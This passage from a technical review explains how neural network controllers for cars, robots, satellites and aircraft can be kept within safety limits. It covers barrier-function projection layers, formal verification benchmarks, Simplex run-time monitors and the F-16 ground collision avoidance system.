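At 30 m/s and 100 metres from the obstacle, h is 25, and with α = 0.5 the car must brake at 3.5 m/s² or more. At 75 metres, h is zero and the car must brake at its maximum of 6 m/s². As long as h isn't negative, full braking satisfies the condition, so the car always has an allowed command. At 70 metres, the condition would require braking at 6.5 m/s², which the car can't do. The safe region of a valid barrier function is therefore a control-invariant set, like the terminal set in MPC, and is just as hard to find for complicated robots.

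*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) uses a backup controller to define the set of safe states without a formula. A state counts as safe if a simulation of the backup from that state reaches a small, proven-safe region in time without breaking a limit. The backup's command is always allowed in such a state, so at least one command is always available there. A network can learn most of the backup without a proof, because the simulation checks what it does. On a simulated quadrotor whose state has ten numbers, the resulting controllers were safe in every test and outperformed all the baselines. The proof assumes that the equations of motion are known exactly, nothing random happens, and the controller samples fast enough.

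### Several limits at once

A real controller usually has several limits, and correcting for one can violate another. Suppose the two thrusters can only push, so u₁ and u₂ must also be at least zero, and the network outputs (0.1, 1.5). Correcting the sum gives (−0.2, 1.2). Raising u₁ to zero gives (0, 1.2), which breaks the limit on the sum again. Repeating both steps gives (0, 1.1), then (0, 1.05). The excess halves each time but never reaches zero. *SOC-Net* (Oh, Min and colleagues, 2026) names two published designs with this weakness, LMI-Net and ΠNet.

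Min and Azizan's HardNet corrects all the limits in one step. If the limits are l ≤ Au ≤ m, with one row of A for each, the output is

u = y + A⁺[max(0, l − Ay) − max(0, Ay − m)],

where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A. This moves each violated quantity exactly to its limit and leaves the others unchanged. With only the limits on u₁ + u₂ and u₁, it turns (0.1, 1.5) into (0.1, 0.9). But the rows of A must be linearly independent, so there can't be more of these two-sided limits than there are commands. Adding the limit on u₂ makes three limits on two commands, and the guarantee is lost.

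In Min and Azizan's control test, a wheeled robot had to avoid two obstacles, each with its own barrier function. HardNet never violated the barrier conditions, and its average cost was 519. A network trained with penalties had a slightly lower cost, 480, but violated the conditions. A standard safety filter also had no violations, but its cost was 948. This comparison slightly favors HardNet, because the filter was correcting a controller designed without regard for obstacles, whereas HardNet's network had been trained to keep the cost low.

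CAffNet, by Zhao and colleagues, works with any number of linear limits. In a region with flat sides, some set of limits, no larger than the number of commands, meets at a corner or edge that belongs to the region. CAffNet therefore computes, for each small set of limits, a point where they all hold with equality. It discards the points that break another limit and picks the one closest to the network's output. For the thrusters, there are six candidates, and CAffNet picks (0, 1). A second trained network can shift the candidates along the boundary if that improves performance.

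Zhao and colleagues tested CAffNet on a wheeled robot with two commands and three obstacles, which impose more limits than HardNet can handle. With HardNet, the robot violated 2.6% of the constraints, no better than with a network trained with penalties, and hit an obstacle. With CAffNet, it violated none. But the number of candidates in CAffNet grows quickly, reaching 1,023 with five outputs and 11 inequalities. A reduced version, CAffNet-Lite, needs only 473 and ran about 45% faster in a test of that size.

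*Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines CAffNet-Lite with barrier functions and lets a network choose α according to the state. In a simple navigation test, a filter with α fixed at 0.1 restricted the robot so much that it never reached its goal. With α = 10, the robot reached the goal with a cost function value of 379. The learned version averaged 226 and violated no constraints, though its cost varied considerably between training runs. The design also kept a simulated fixed-wing aircraft outside forbidden zones. The safety proof assumes that the barrier function is valid and that the learned α always leaves at least one command available, but training alone doesn't ensure the latter. The commands can also change abruptly when two corrections are equally close.

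### Curved and divided limits

Some limits are nonlinear, such as a limit on total thrust in two directions, u₁² + u₂² ≤ 1. Suppose the network outputs (2, 0). *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) handles general nonlinear constraints by approximating them as linear near the current output, taking a slightly shortened correction step, and repeating. With the step-shortening constant from the paper's experiment, u₁ goes from 2 to 1.26, 1.04 and 1.003. More repetitions bring it as close to 1 as we like, but it always stays slightly over the limit.

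Goertzen and colleagues prove that the violation shrinks exponentially if the constraints are sufficiently well behaved. They tested the method on a network that outputs ten-step plans for a wheeled robot. After 500 correction steps, the plans' objective values were on average 1.4% worse than those of a conventional solver, and the largest violation of an obstacle constraint was 0.006. The plans also had to obey the robot's equations of motion, where the largest error was 0.058. A safety margin could absorb the obstacle error but not the error in the equations of motion, because these are equalities and leave no room for a margin.

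An exact correction exists for some curved limits. In the thrust example, scaling (2, 0) down to (1, 0) is enough. Oh and colleagues extend this to a larger family of limits, which includes the friction limits on a robot's feet and barrier conditions with a margin for model error. Their correction needs at most one number per limit from an iterative calculation. Stopping that calculation early makes the correction less accurate but never breaks the limit. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for ellipsoids. Its network and safety layer together fit into about 36 KiB of flash memory on a small microcontroller, so these layers don't necessarily require a powerful computer.

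Another difficulty arises when the allowed set has separate parts. A robot may pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but averaging the two paths would cause a collision. *ShardNet* trains a second network to predict which part is closest, then projects onto that part. A wrong prediction makes the correction larger than necessary, but the corrected command is still allowed, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the second network's accuracy.

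The developers tried it on a simple simulated mass pushed by a force, with safe regions learned by networks. In 3,000 ten-step runs, there were no violations when they had verified the safe region. With an unverified region, 0.667% of runs broke a safety limit and 0.167% reached a state with no allowed command. These failures came from errors in the region, as the projection worked in every run. The developers consider these results promising if failures of about 1% are tolerable, but a real controller would run for far more than ten steps.

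| Design | Limits it handles | Satisfaction | Violations in its own tests | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardNet, by Min and Azizan | Linear, no more than the number of commands | Exact | None | 2.7 ms, against 0.23 ms for a plain network and 579 ms for a filter with a solver |
| CAffNet, by Zhao and colleagues | Any number of linear limits | Exact | None | 1,563 ms, against 43 ms for a plain network |
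| Safe-by-design controller, by Zhao and colleagues | Linear limits from barrier functions, with a learned α | Exact | None | 11.3 s, against 0.44 s for a plain network and 13 to 14.5 s for filters with a solver |
| *ShardNet* | Unions of regions with flat sides | Exact | None with verified safe regions | One small optimisation per command |
| HardNet++, by Goertzen and colleagues | General nonlinear | Within a tolerance | Up to 0.058 | 500 correction steps per output |

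Each time is for a whole test set. The tests differed, so the times can't be compared between rows.

### Training with the layer in place

Engineers can add a projection layer to a trained network or include it during training. When Zhao and colleagues added CAffNet's layer after training, the robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached its goal. The network had learned to drive straight through the obstacle, and the layer only stopped it from doing so. When the layer was included during training, the network learned to go around.

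But the layer can remove information that training needs. At 0.04 rad/s, the satellite's layer turns network outputs of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10 N m into 0.05 N m. All three earn the same reward, so gradient descent has no basis for preferring one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing and finds that it does more harm when the layer is part of the network than when training treats it as part of the plant. One remedy is to add a soft constraint that penalises the size of the correction, so that the network learns to stay within the limits by itself, while the layer still enforces them as hard constraints.

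### What carries the guarantee?

In all the exact designs, the proof holds for every setting of the network's weights, including the random ones before training. The guarantee therefore comes entirely from the added layer, not from learning. That layer is a piece of classical control, an explicit formula derived from a model of the plant. This partly supports the sceptics, since none of these results shows that a network learned to respect a limit.

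A neural network controller can have the guarantee because the layer is part of the controller, and gradients pass through it as they do through any other layer. Min and Azizan also prove that a large enough network with the layer can still approximate any continuous controller that satisfies the limits. To check the guarantee, engineers can ignore the network's weights and examine a few lines of code, the barrier function and the model.

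Every design here assumes that an allowed command exists, that the measured state is correct and that the model is good enough. These assumptions still need careful checking. Zhao and colleagues note that their guarantee for CAffNet covers only the constraints someone specified, so it does not protect against a hazard the designers left out.

Mestres and colleagues note that an optimisation solver in a flight control loop would need certification for every flight scenario, which is difficult, so they derive explicit formulas for the solution instead. In a simulated aircraft with limits on its roll and yaw rates, the controller had to search for the right formula at only 8 of 3,000 time steps. But the limits were soft constraints, because violations were penalised rather than forbidden to ensure that a solution always existed, though the aircraft stayed within the limits in the simulation.

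A controller can stay within every limit and still be useless. If the network's weights were random, the layer would still keep the satellite below 0.05 rad/s, but the satellite would turn aimlessly. The layer may also make stability worse. *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (Lawan, Carrasco and Su, 2026) shows that switching between the original and the corrected command can destabilise a loop that is stable in either mode alone.

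A layer can also enforce stability, because requiring a Lyapunov function to fall is a linear condition on the command. But this condition may conflict with the other limits. For the satellite's earlier Lyapunov function V, with k = 0.4 N m per radian, the command u must satisfy ω(u + 0.4θ) ≤ 0 to keep V from rising. If the satellite is 0.5 radians past its target and still turning away, this requires a braking torque of at least 0.2 N m. The motor can deliver at most 0.1 N m, so no command satisfies both limits. A different Lyapunov function could resolve the conflict, but someone has to find it and prove that it works.

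## Can a trained network be proved to respect its limits?

A safety layer guarantees that its limits hold whatever the network's weights are. The alternative is to use the network without one and prove that it stays within the limits with the particular weights that training produced. Once training ends, the network is a fixed formula. Testing evaluates that formula at one input at a time, whereas formal verification proves a statement about every input in a region.

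Such a proof doesn't depend on where the weights came from. Write ReLU(y) for max(0, y). A motor that clips a commanded torque y to ±0.05 N m delivers

ReLU(y + 0.05) − ReLU(y − 0.05) − 0.05,

which is a network with two units. The satellite's clipped proportional-derivative law is therefore already a very small neural network, and the function W from earlier proves that it brings the satellite to its target from every starting state. For networks with thousands of weights, engineers need software to find the proof.

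### Bounding a small network

Suppose a controller computes

u = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

for states x between 0 and 2, and we want to prove that |u| ≤ 1. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, replaces each number with a range. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1, so u lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This is correct but too loose to prove the limit. For u to be 2, x would have to be 2 in one term and at most 1 in the other. Interval arithmetic allows this because it ignores the fact that both terms contain the same x.

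We can prove the limit by splitting the range of x at 1 and simplifying the formula for u on each part. Between 0 and 1, ReLU(x − 1) is zero, so u = x. Between 1 and 2, u = x − (x − 1) = 1. The output therefore ranges from 0 to 1, which is within the limit. Splitting isn't enough if interval arithmetic still bounds the two terms separately. On the upper half, that gives a range of 0 to 2, and cutting that half into 100 equal pieces still gives 0.99 to 1.01.

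Satisfiability solvers instead search for a violation, which here means an x for which u > 1. The solver checks the possible combinations of units being on (positive) or off (zero). If both units are on, u is 1. If only ReLU(x) is on, x is at most 1 and u = x. If both are off, u is 0. None of these cases allows u > 1, so no violation exists. When a network does have a violation, the solver returns it as a counterexample. For the three-unit network from earlier, which was correct at both of its training samples, a solver could return x = 0.5, where the command is 2.5 and the limit is 1.

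A network with n such units has up to 2ⁿ on/off combinations. Solvers rule out most of them in bulk, but some cases remain hard. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) proves that checking a Lyapunov function built from these units is co-NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to confirm, but no known method can always prove quickly that none exists.

Linear bound propagation encloses each unit between two straight lines. In the example, ReLU(x) is simply x, while ReLU(x − 1) is at most x/2 and at least α(x − 1) for any α from 0 to 1. Therefore

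x/2 ≤ u ≤ x − α(x − 1).

The lower bound is never negative. With α = 0, the upper bound reaches 2, but with α = 1 it is 1, which proves that the limit holds without splitting. Verification tools search for good values of α automatically.

In larger networks, the first bounds are usually too loose to prove that the limits hold. The tool then splits the input region, or a unit into its on and off cases, and bounds each part separately. It keeps splitting only the parts it has not yet proved, a procedure called branch and bound. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe a tool that processes tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor. They say satisfiability solvers typically scale poorly because they make little use of such hardware.

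Bounds on slope and curvature can reduce the number of parts. Suppose a quantity that must stay negative equals −0.5 at the centre of a part. If it changes by at most 3 per unit of distance, it is negative everywhere within 0.17 of the centre. If we also know that its slope is 1 at the centre and changes by at most 3 per unit, the safe distance doubles to 0.33. With six state variables, doubling the width of each part divides the number of parts by 64. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses bounds of this type because plain intervals often prove nothing on large regions.

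### Collision-avoidance networks

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLU units, takes five numbers that describe the encounter, and scores five possible pieces of advice. The system gives the one with the lowest score. In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks with a satisfiability solver called Reluplex. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

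Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, tested current tools on 186 combinations of network and property. Three tools settled every case, most in under five seconds each. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47, about a quarter of the total.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 statements about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but each statement covered only small changes to one image. Another benchmark tests whether a controller for a simplified quadrotor is stable. The network has only 275 parameters and six inputs, but the statements cover much larger regions of states. Two tools settled all 80 statements, and the next best settled nine.

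### Following the closed loop

The ACAS Xu proofs establish which advice a network gives in a single output, but not whether the two aircraft stay apart. Proving that they stay apart requires analyzing the plant and the controller together. Reachability analysis does this by starting with a set of initial states and computing a set guaranteed to contain every state the plant could be in one step later. It repeats this for as many steps as the proof should cover.

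The computed set can grow even when the plant is settling. Suppose the next state is x + u, the controller sends u = −0.5x, and x starts in [−1, 1]. The true range halves at every step. But interval arithmetic treats x and u as unrelated, so it adds [−1, 1] and [−0.5, 0.5] to get [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten steps, the true state is within 0.001 of zero, while the computed range is ±58. Practical tools therefore track how the command depends on the state, and they often split the starting set.

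In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) applied four tools to 12 closed-loop problems. The plants have at most 12 state variables, and the controllers at most about a thousand units.

| Problem | State variables | Hidden layers of the controller | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps a safe distance from the car ahead | 6 | 5 layers of 20 units | 5 s | Four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
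| Rotating rigid body avoids a set of states | 6 | 3 layers of 64 | 3 s | Three tools proved it, in 3.2 to 7.2 s |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | Two tools proved it, in 135 and 412 s |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | Four tools proved it, in 2.3 to 33 s |
| Quadrotor reaches and holds an altitude | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | 5 s | Two tools proved it, in 33 and 3,466 s |
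| Spacecraft docks within a speed limit | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | 40 s | No tool proved or disproved it |

The quadrotor can start up to 0.4 metres from a given point along each of three axes, with a velocity of up to 0.4 m/s along each axis. The slower of the two successful tools had to split this set of starting states into 1,024 pieces. A third tool succeeded only when the set was a hundred times narrower in each of the six position and velocity dimensions.

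The rotating body is the closest to a satellite like InnoCube, and its controller has hidden layers of the same size. But the proof covers a starting set only 0.01 wide in each of the six state variables. Covering values from −1 to 1 in all six would take 6.4 × 10¹³ boxes of that size, or about six million years on one machine at three seconds per box. Larger boxes would help if the tools could handle them, but the satellite's Lyapunov proof covers every starting state in a few lines.

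In the docking problem, simulated spacecraft behaved well and the controller may well be safe, but the tools couldn't prove it because the computed set grew too large to be useful. For a 12-variable aircraft model, the result was clearly negative. Three tools found a starting state from which the aircraft left its limits, and in one tool's run this took at most 0.7 seconds.

Training a controller on whole sets of states instead of individual points can make it easier to verify. For the robot with an obstacle, one tool proved the ordinary controller, trained on points, safe in 412 seconds and the robust one, trained on sets, in 2.3 seconds.

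Closed-loop verification hasn't advanced much in the past year. The 2025 and 2026 competitions used the same 12 problems, and Sasaki and colleagues report that the returning tools settled essentially the same ones in both years, although one tool became considerably faster.

### Certificates found by training

Each of these reachability proofs covers a few seconds. Lyapunov and barrier functions cover all future time, because they need only a condition that holds at every single state in a region, as Jimenez Rodriguez (2026), in *Constructive Learning for Agile Underactuated Control*, emphasises. If the plant moves from x to f(x, π(x)) in one step, where π is the controller, a Lyapunov function V must satisfy

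V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x)

everywhere in the region except at the target. The plant model, the controller and V together form one large formula, so the tools that bound a network's output can also check this condition.

The hard part is finding V. A second network can supply a candidate, because a verifier will catch a bad one. Training adjusts V, and often the controller too, until the condition holds at sampled states. The verifier then searches the whole region for a violation. If it finds one, that state is added to the training data and training resumes. If it proves that there are none, V is a valid certificate. This process may never finish.

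Sometimes more training can't remove a counterexample, and the region being verified has to shrink instead. If a plant diverges without control and its actuators are limited, no controller can stabilise it from every state. For example, if dx/dt = x + u and u is limited to ±1, any verified region must lie within |x| < 1.

Proving that V decreases is also hard near the target. V stops changing at the target, so close to it V decreases too little for the bounds to distinguish from zero. Many methods therefore accept a small tolerance or leave out a small area around the target. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) presents a method that avoids this gap. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* combines two proofs for a controller that holds an iron ball at a set height. A satisfiability solver checks the Lyapunov conditions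 over the chosen region, and a standard linear analysis covers the area right around the target.

Verified regions have grown quickly. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports regions with 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods. When a plant has many state variables, a large increase in volume can mean a much smaller increase in width. With six, a region with 150,000 times the volume is about 7.3 times as wide in each direction. Verification was also 40 to 10,000 times faster than with dReal, a widely used satisfiability solver.

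A certificate can also allow for some error in the plant model. Jimenez Rodriguez certified a controller for a segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. A segway that starts in the verified region, which contains every state where V is at most 0.15, stays there even if each of its physical parameters is off by up to 2%. This improves on a proof for one exact model, but a heavier rider could easily change the total mass by more than 2%.

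### Proofs of failure

The same mathematics can prove that a controller fails. Cyranka and colleagues, whose search for bad trajectories was described earlier, went on to prove that some of the trajectories they found exist. The proof is needed because rounding errors in a long simulation could produce a trajectory that the exact equations don't have.

One way to prove that a controller can repeat the same motion forever is to treat the states of one cycle as unknowns x₀, x₁, …, xₘ. Each state must lead to the next, and the last must lead back to the first. A computer finds an approximate solution. Interval arithmetic then shows that a correction step, similar to Newton's method, maps a small ball around that solution into itself and brings any two points in the ball closer together. A theorem then guarantees that the ball contains exactly one true solution.

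One of their proofs concerns a 25-unit network trained to swing a pole upright on a cart and balance it. They score each trajectory with a penalty, which would be −2,000 for 2,000 steps of perfect balancing. They proved that some trajectories in the training simulator have a penalty of at least 6,263. With a slightly different rule for advancing time, they proved a penalty of at least 2.68 million.

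For a larger network, with hidden layers of 400 and 300 units, they proved that there is a repeating motion that never comes closer than 0.036 to the target. They believe this was the first such proof for a deep network controller. The motion is only a small wobble, though, and its average penalty could be as low as −0.914 per step, compared with −1 for perfect balancing. Their search found much worse trajectories for this network, but they couldn't prove bounds on the penalties because the intervals grew too fast.

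They also proved that a one-line formula from another paper can leave a pendulum oscillating forever instead of settling upright.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof about a neural network controller covers only the plant model used in the proof. In the competition's quadrotor benchmark, that model is itself a neural network, trained to approximate the quadrotor's equations so that the verification tools can handle it. Extending a proof from this approximation to the original equations, let alone to a real quadrotor, would need a separate bound on the error.

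Whether a controller can be proved to meet its requirements also depends on the timing assumed in the model. In one of the ARCH-COMP problems, a controller has to bring a pendulum into a target range within half a second. Three tools proved that it does if it sends a new command every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between. A fourth tool assumed that the command changes continuously, in which case the same controller fails.

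The model can also include people. Another of these problems puts collision-avoidance networks in a closed loop with a pilot who follows their advice. The aircraft is descending towards another one about 130 feet below. If the pilot always picks the middle of the allowed accelerations, the tools proved that the aircraft stay apart for initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second. With the same networks and a pilot who always picks the worst allowed acceleration, the proof holds only for 19.5 feet per second, and at 22.5 the aircraft come too close.

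Most of these proofs assume that the controller receives the true state. Proofs are especially hard when the controller relies on a camera, because nobody can write down the set of all images that a real runway might produce. One VNN-COMP benchmark, for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera, addresses this by placing an image generator in front of the controller. The generator turns the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for the surroundings into a picture. Nine tools settled all 60 questions about the combined network, but the answers apply only to pictures the generator can make, which may not include those affected by fog or a dirty lens.

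Rounding creates a smaller gap, because many verification tools assume exact arithmetic while the network runs with limited precision. Ladner and colleagues note that a counterexample very close to the limit may be valid or invalid depending on how the computer does the calculation. A small margin usually covers this error for a command limit. The error is harder to allow for in a stability proof near the target, where the quantity being checked is almost zero.

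The verifier could also be wrong. In the 2026 competition, eight of 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One unfinished tool did so 955 times, which its developer blamed on a late bug. The winner did so once, on a benchmark designed to hide counterexamples. The second-place tool, built in two months with an AI coding assistant, never did. Ladner and colleagues suggest eventually requiring competitors to output proofs that a separate program can check.

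A proof covers only the properties someone wrote down. The ten ACAS Xu properties don't cover everything a pilot would want from a collision-avoidance system.

Classical proofs share most of these gaps, including dependence on a correct model and working sensors. The two kinds of proof differ mainly in how much they cover and how easy they are to check. The satellite's proof holds for every inertia and every starting state, and an engineer can check it by hand. A network's proof usually covers one set of weights and a limited region, and it relies on a complicated program. Engineers also have to run the verifier again whenever they retrain the network. This is easy when a run takes 33 seconds, but it may be impossible if no tool can yet handle the controller.

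## How can an unproven controller be kept safe while it runs?

Run-time assurance needs no proof about the network, because a separate monitor checks the network's commands while the plant is running. The monitor only has to check whether the latest command is safe in the plant's current state. It overrides the network with a trusted backup controller before the plant crosses a limit.

The barrier-function layers described earlier can do this job by adjusting commands gradually. The Simplex architecture does it by switching between two controllers.

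### The Simplex architecture

In a Simplex system, an advanced controller, such as a neural network, normally commands the plant. A backup controller, usually a simple classical one, only has to keep the plant safe. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the basic procedure. At each time step, the monitor

1. predicts the state that the advanced controller's command would produce,
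2. checks whether the backup could still keep the plant within its limits from there, and
3. passes the command on if so, or switches to the backup if not.

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the backup can keep the plant within its limits indefinitely. It is usually smaller than the set of states that satisfy the limits. For example, the car from earlier, travelling at 30 m/s with an obstacle 70 metres ahead, hasn't hit anything yet, but no backup can prevent a collision.

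Safety can be proved by induction. Suppose the plant is in a recoverable state. If the monitor passes the advanced controller's command, the next state is recoverable because the monitor has just checked it. If the monitor switches to the backup, the backup keeps the plant in the recoverable region by definition. The same argument applies at every later step, so a plant that starts in the region never leaves it. The proof doesn't depend on how the advanced controller chooses its commands, so it holds even for a network trained to crash the plant.

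### Stopping a mobile robot

Suppose a mobile robot drives at 2 m/s. Its brakes take 0.1 s to engage and then slow it at 4 m/s². It travels 0.2 m during the delay and 2²/(2 × 4) = 0.5 m while braking, so it needs 0.7 m to stop. The monitor must trigger the brakes before an obstacle is that close.

If the monitor checks only the current distance, ten times a second, it may act too late. At 0.8 m it would not intervene, and by the next check the robot would be 0.6 m away and unable to stop in time. Predicting one step ahead prevents this. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a cruder alternative, which shrinks the recoverable region by the maximum change in state over one time step. At a constant 2 m/s, this raises the threshold by 0.2 m, to 0.9 m.

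Prediction also lets the monitor distinguish between commands. Suppose the obstacle is 1 m away. If the network commands the robot to hold its speed, the robot will be 0.8 m away at the next check and will need 0.7 m to stop, so the monitor passes the command. If the network commands an acceleration of 4 m/s², the robot will be 0.78 m away, moving at 2.4 m/s, and will need 0.96 m to stop. The monitor therefore switches to the backup, which stops the robot with 0.3 m to spare.

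If the floor is wet and the brakes can only manage 2 m/s², the robot needs 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 m to stop. A monitor that still uses 0.7 m will brake too late, and the robot will hit the obstacle at about 1.4 m/s. The monitor and backup both work as designed, but the braking model is wrong. Designers can assume the worst braking they expect, but then the robot has to slow to about 1.5 m/s by the time it is 0.7 m from an obstacle, even on a dry floor.

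Speed and separation monitoring applies the same arithmetic to industrial robots that share a space with people. Sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows or stops before that distance becomes too small. The minimum distance must allow for the person's movement. If someone walks towards the mobile robot at 1.6 m/s, they cover 0.96 m in the 0.6 s the robot takes to stop on a dry floor, which raises the minimum distance from 0.7 m to 1.66 m.

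### Computing the recoverable region

For the robot, one formula gives the recoverable region. For other plants, engineers can use a Lyapunov function. Hobbs and colleagues take a mass whose position x and velocity v must both stay between −1 and 1, with a backup that applies the acceleration −x − v. Under this backup, the function

V = 1.2x² + 0.2xv + 1.1v²

never rises, and every state with V ≤ 1 is within the limits. All those states are therefore recoverable. They make up about 69% of the allowed states, and Hobbs and colleagues note that the true recoverable region is larger. Such gaps tend to be worse for complicated plants, and each safe state left out is one where the monitor may override a harmless command.

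The alternative is to simulate the backup while the plant is running, as in Yun, Li and Azizan's method, described earlier. This can handle plants too complicated for a formula, but errors in the model have more time to build up in a longer simulation. The simulation also checks only a finite number of points, so the plant could cross a limit between two of them unless the designers add a margin.

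Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that checks during operation can replace a safety proof for the backup controller. The backup proposes a sequence of commands, which the monitor simulates before approving. If a new sequence fails the check, the plant follows the last approved one, much as an MPC controller can fall back on its previous plan. In one case study, F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoid colliding with others in their group, even though the networks sometimes produce unsafe commands.

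### Returning control

Once the plant is safe again, the monitor can return control to the network. If it does so immediately and the network still commands acceleration towards the obstacle, the robot may alternate between braking and accelerating several times a second. This chattering can wear out motors and brakes. Designers can reduce it by requiring extra distance from the obstacle before control returns, or by keeping the backup controller active for a minimum time.

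Frequent switching between controllers can make a stable system unstable, as the safety layers described earlier can. Suppose the state is a pair of numbers (p, q). Controller A turns it into (2q, 0) at each step, and controller B turns it into (0, 2p). Either controller alone brings every state to zero in two steps. But if they alternate, starting with B, the state (1, 0) becomes (0, 2), then (4, 0), then (0, 8), and keeps growing. If each controller runs for at least two steps at a time, the state always reaches zero. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a looser version of this rule, which allows some quick switches as long as the average time between switches is long enough.

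The proof that the plant stays in the recoverable region holds no matter how often the monitor switches controllers. In this example, a Simplex monitor would stop the growth at the region's edge. Chattering, or rapid switching, is mainly a risk to performance and hardware, but it can also undermine the safety proof if the model ignores how actuators respond to it.

Sources disagree about whether Simplex or safety filters chatter more. Hobbs and colleagues associate chattering with Simplex and recommend gradual filters as the smoother option. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) instead lists chattering as a drawback of safety filters and describes Simplex as better suited to computers with limited resources.

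### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The US Air Force has used run-time assurance on F-16 fighters since late 2014. In its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the human pilot is the advanced controller. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g, and compares this path with a digital terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre itself.

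The altitude an aircraft needs to pull out of a dive is equivalent to the robot's stopping distance. An F-16 diving at 45° and 400 knots (206 m/s) loses about 320 metres during the pull-up, assuming a net 4 g is available to curve its path after accounting for gravity. If it must first roll its wings level, each second of rolling adds another 146 metres.

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

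By the time flight testing ended in 2010, the system had flown 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. The 3/n rule from earlier puts the failure rate below about 0.18% per recovery with 95% confidence, if the tests represent real emergencies. Hobbs and colleagues cite an overall reliability of 98%, so the tests probably didn't cover every way the system can fail.

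Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli arm gave the same numbers as minimums in December 2026, when announcing that Israel's F-16s would also get the system. These saves are strong evidence that run-time assurance can work in service, but they don't give a failure rate because the count leaves out any collisions the system failed to prevent.

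The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system therefore doesn't act during landing or aerial refuelling, or if the aircraft is too slow or a subsystem it depends on has failed. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers decided that a recovery should begin no more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In the 45° dive, the aircraft descends about 220 metres in that time.

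### Learned controllers in flight

Auto GCAS shows that a monitor and backup can correct a human pilot, but there is less flight evidence for neural networks. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports tests of a barrier-function filter on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in September 2024. The filter passed all 14 test points, including some where the pilot deliberately pushed against the safety limits. As with Auto GCAS, the advanced controller was a human. The result is relevant to networks because the filter works the same way whatever produces the commands, but a pilot can try only a few kinds of bad command in a week of flying.

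*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied such a filter to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. In a simulation using a model of the VISTA aircraft based on flight data, the filter had to steer the VISTA away from an oncoming aircraft.

AI agents have also flown real fighters, with a person as the backup. D'Urso (2026), in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*, describes an F-16 in which the pilot can change between human and AI control with a switch. This is sensible for a test programme, but it relies on the pilot to notice a problem in time, and a test pilot in the 737 MAX simulator session described earlier needed more than ten seconds.

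An independent monitor supervised a neural network in orbit on the InnoCube satellite. Unlike a Simplex monitor, it acted only after the satellite had crossed a limit.

### What ASTM F3269 requires

The standards body ASTM International has turned these ideas into requirements for designers, mainly of unmanned aircraft. Its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) calls the unproven part a "complex function", which can be a neural network, a commercial product or a human. An input manager checks the incoming data, a safety monitor determines which function should be in control, a switch gives that function control, and one or more recovery functions serve as backups. These four components must meet the level of assurance set by a safety assessment, but the complex function doesn't have to.

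Designers must account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. They must define the bounds that keep the aircraft safe and an earlier threshold at which the monitor acts. A recovery function must have a command ready when the monitor selects it, and switching must not cause a harmful jolt.

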